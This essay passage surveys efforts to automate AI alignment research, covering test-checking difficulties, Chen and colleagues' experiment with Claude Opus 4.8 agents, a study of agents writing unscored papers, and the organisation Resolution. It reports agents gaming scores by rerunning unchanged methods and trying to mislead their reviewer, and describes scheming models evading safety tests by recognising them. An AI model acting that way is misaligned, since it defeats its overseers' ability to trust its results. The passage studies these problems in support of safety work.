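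Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build good automated alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that can't be checked. He also finds it somewhat reassuring that the difficulty of checking AI work will slow capabilities research and other sciences too, so companies will try hard to overcome it. But he thinks mistakes in those fields may matter less, and the solutions may come too late to help alignment.

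One reader of the essay replied that ordinary experiments also depend on conceptual judgement. The reader had found two figures for how long brain cells take to reabsorb a chemical messenger, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would only confirm both figures. The reader's explanation was that one group had not measured what it thought it had. Carlsmith answered that once an AI suggests such an explanation, people can probably test it. That is true of the mistakes an AI points out, but no experiment can confirm an AI's claim that nothing is missing from a paper.

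The difference between the two kinds of work could shift research towards whatever is easy to grade. Suppose a safe design needs 50 person-years of experiments and 10 of conceptual work, and AI makes the experiments ten times faster. The total falls from 60 person-years to 15, and the conceptual share rises from a sixth to two thirds. The field should therefore move people towards conceptual work. But each person who stays with experiments now has ten times as many results to show a funder, which makes Wentworth's selection effect much stronger.

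The resulting evidence could also mislead. Suppose five safety tests each miss a scheming model 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all five miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If half of each test's misses happen because the model recognises all five as tests, all five miss it about once in ten cases. Bowkis and colleagues fear that these shared failures will be more common in research done by AI agents, because many copies of the same agent will do the work. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

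### Ten problems that people chose

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment on how well agents can do the checkable kind of work. The three ran it partly at Anthropic, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the researcher. They, not the agents, chose ten failures that others had studied widely and that a model in public use could plausibly show. These were sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistakes), giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in data, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

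For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a way to train a small model, trained it for about half an hour, received a score and shared the result with the others. The score came from three to five benchmarks. For each one, the evaluation program calculated the share of the possible improvement that the agent had achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

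If the maximum score is 1, a model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has achieved half of the possible improvement. The program combined these shares by taking their geometric mean. Three shares of 0.5 give 0.5, while shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 give 0, although both sets have an ordinary average of 0.5. An agent therefore gained nothing by improving on some benchmarks and ignoring another.

The agents improved the models on all ten failures, and their leading methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods. They produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

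Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not see a score and try again. The winning agent method was also the best of about 150, so its score exaggerates its quality. If all 150 were equally good and random error in the scores had a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high on average. The people had only about four ideas per failure, so they had less chance to benefit from luck. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and better incentives, might also have produced stronger ideas.

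In another test, 30 agent runs began with a human idea and 30 chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. This is weaker evidence against Nesov than it seems, because all 60 runs began by reading published human research, and 98% of the methods for sycophancy built on a single approach from that literature. A run on sycophancy without the literature review achieved 20.7% of the possible improvement, compared with 29.4% for a run with it. That was only one run of each kind, but it suggests that agents can benefit from earlier human research even if they don't need a person to tell them where to begin.

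A monitoring program caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight cases, they tried to mislead the reviewer that approved their plans. The agents, the reviewer and the judge that confirmed the cheating were all Claude Opus 4.8, so they may have had the same blind spots.

The agents could only work on failures that people had already identified and learned to measure. Nobody could have given them emergent misalignment to work on before Betley's team came across it. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents search for methods, and then refine the best methods. The researcher's test for coding assistants would fit this arrangement well. Once she has built it, agents can look for ways to reduce the false claims it finds, and she can move on to the assistants that recognise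 when they are being tested.

### Two questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, two questions with no score to improve. Each was the central question of a paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One was about the characters that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and extra money for experiments. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

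The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven people surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But they rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The one studying characters planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other used small experiments to rule out six approaches within 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could exist. Programs that reviewed the drafts found many of the faults the authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again, although both had more than half of their $3,000 left at the end. This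 looks much like the drift towards easy problems that Wentworth described in people, but grants and careers can't explain it here.

Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Several members of the core team also disclosed that they had publicly argued that runaway self-improvement by AI was unlikely to come soon. When the team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same faults appeared. Still, the agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave broadly, an incidental result that may interest people who study emergent misalignment.

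Both experiments used the same model, so the difference in results is probably due in large part to the task. An agent that gets a score every half hour can recover from poor judgement by trying again, while one without a score has to recognise for itself that an approach has failed. The researcher could reasonably let today's agents write her catalogue software, but if she asked one to explain why networks resemble each other, she might get a careful paper about a much smaller question. Nesov's premise that AI can continue an unfinished theory is still a forecast.

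### Resolution

One new organisation is trying to make automated research easier to check by combining it with theory. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate as a way to supervise AI, and six colleagues announced it in *Sequent* in June 2026. They came from the UK's AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that applies a mathematical theory of learning to alignment. Two weeks later, Irving announced that the organisation, first called Sequent, was changing its name to Resolution. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution reports that $52 million of the grant from the foundation, formerly Open Philanthropy, depends on hiring and computing needs.

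Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, the founders want reasons to expect that it will behave well. They are pursuing several theoretical approaches at once and admit that all of them could fail. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AI companies have no data from superintelligent systems and rely too much on good behaviour carrying over to new situations. At DeepMind, his team had trained Sparrow to avoid racist remarks when it answered factual questions. After further training on poetry, it still answered those questions properly but readily wrote horribly racist poems.

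Irving thinks a mathematical model can help people study situations they cannot yet create. Research on debate has already combined theory and experiment. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Some won with long, plausible arguments that contained a flaw neither side could find. Theorists could then describe this problem mathematically. It would also affect AI systems that check one another's research, and Irving says nobody has a good solution.

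Resolution also expects theory to help sort the results of automated research. Suppose only 10 of every 100 results from agents are right, and a theoretical check passes 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 9 right results and 18 wrong ones pass, so a third of them are right. If an experimental check with the same error rates follows, about 8 right results and 4 wrong ones remain, and more than two thirds are right. The second check helps this much only if wrong results that pass the theoretical check are no more likely than other wrong results to pass the experimental one. Resolution's founders are not confident that automation will work in time, and two of them, Irving and Jacob Pfau, helped write the critique by Bowkis and colleagues.

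In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Jeremy Gillen announces a group that includes Garrabrant and Demski and will continue MIRI's kind of theory. He thinks curiosity is a valuable motive alongside the danger from AI, because without it people easily drift away from the deep confusions they need to resolve. Unlike Nesov, who claims that short timelines leave the value of this work intact, Gillen expects his team's research, and most other safety research, to be of little use if superintelligence comes soon. He considers delaying superintelligence generally a higher priority. He is unsure how much AI will speed up his team's work.

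### Faster research on both sides

Before joining Resolution, Gillen also worried that a group devoted to automating alignment research might end up improving AI capabilities. One researcher had raised this objection before Resolution existed, in a discussion under *Alignment research requires strong consequentialist reasoning*, welcoming tools that would help alignment researchers but opposing them if they helped capabilities researchers equally.

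Suppose dangerous AI is four years away and alignment will take ten. If a tool doubles the speed of both capability and alignment research, dangerous AI arrives in two years and alignment takes five. Alignment still comes too late, and governments have half as long to act. If a tool instead triples the speed of alignment research alone, alignment takes three years and four months, and is ready before dangerous AI arrives. Real tools may well speed up capability more than alignment, because agents learn fastest where success is easy to measure, and capability is easier to measure than alignment. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

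Defenders of automated alignment can answer that AI companies will automate capabilities research regardless of what a nonprofit does. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. As with RLHF, this answer is weak if several safety-minded teams rely on it. It is stronger if the nonprofit only learns to use existing models well, and Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will do only this.

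Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after reviewing its results for harmful uses, and hopes to share its tools with similar organisations. A tool that catches errors in automated alignment research would probably catch many of the same errors in automated capabilities research, so reviewers may find the most useful tools hardest to release.
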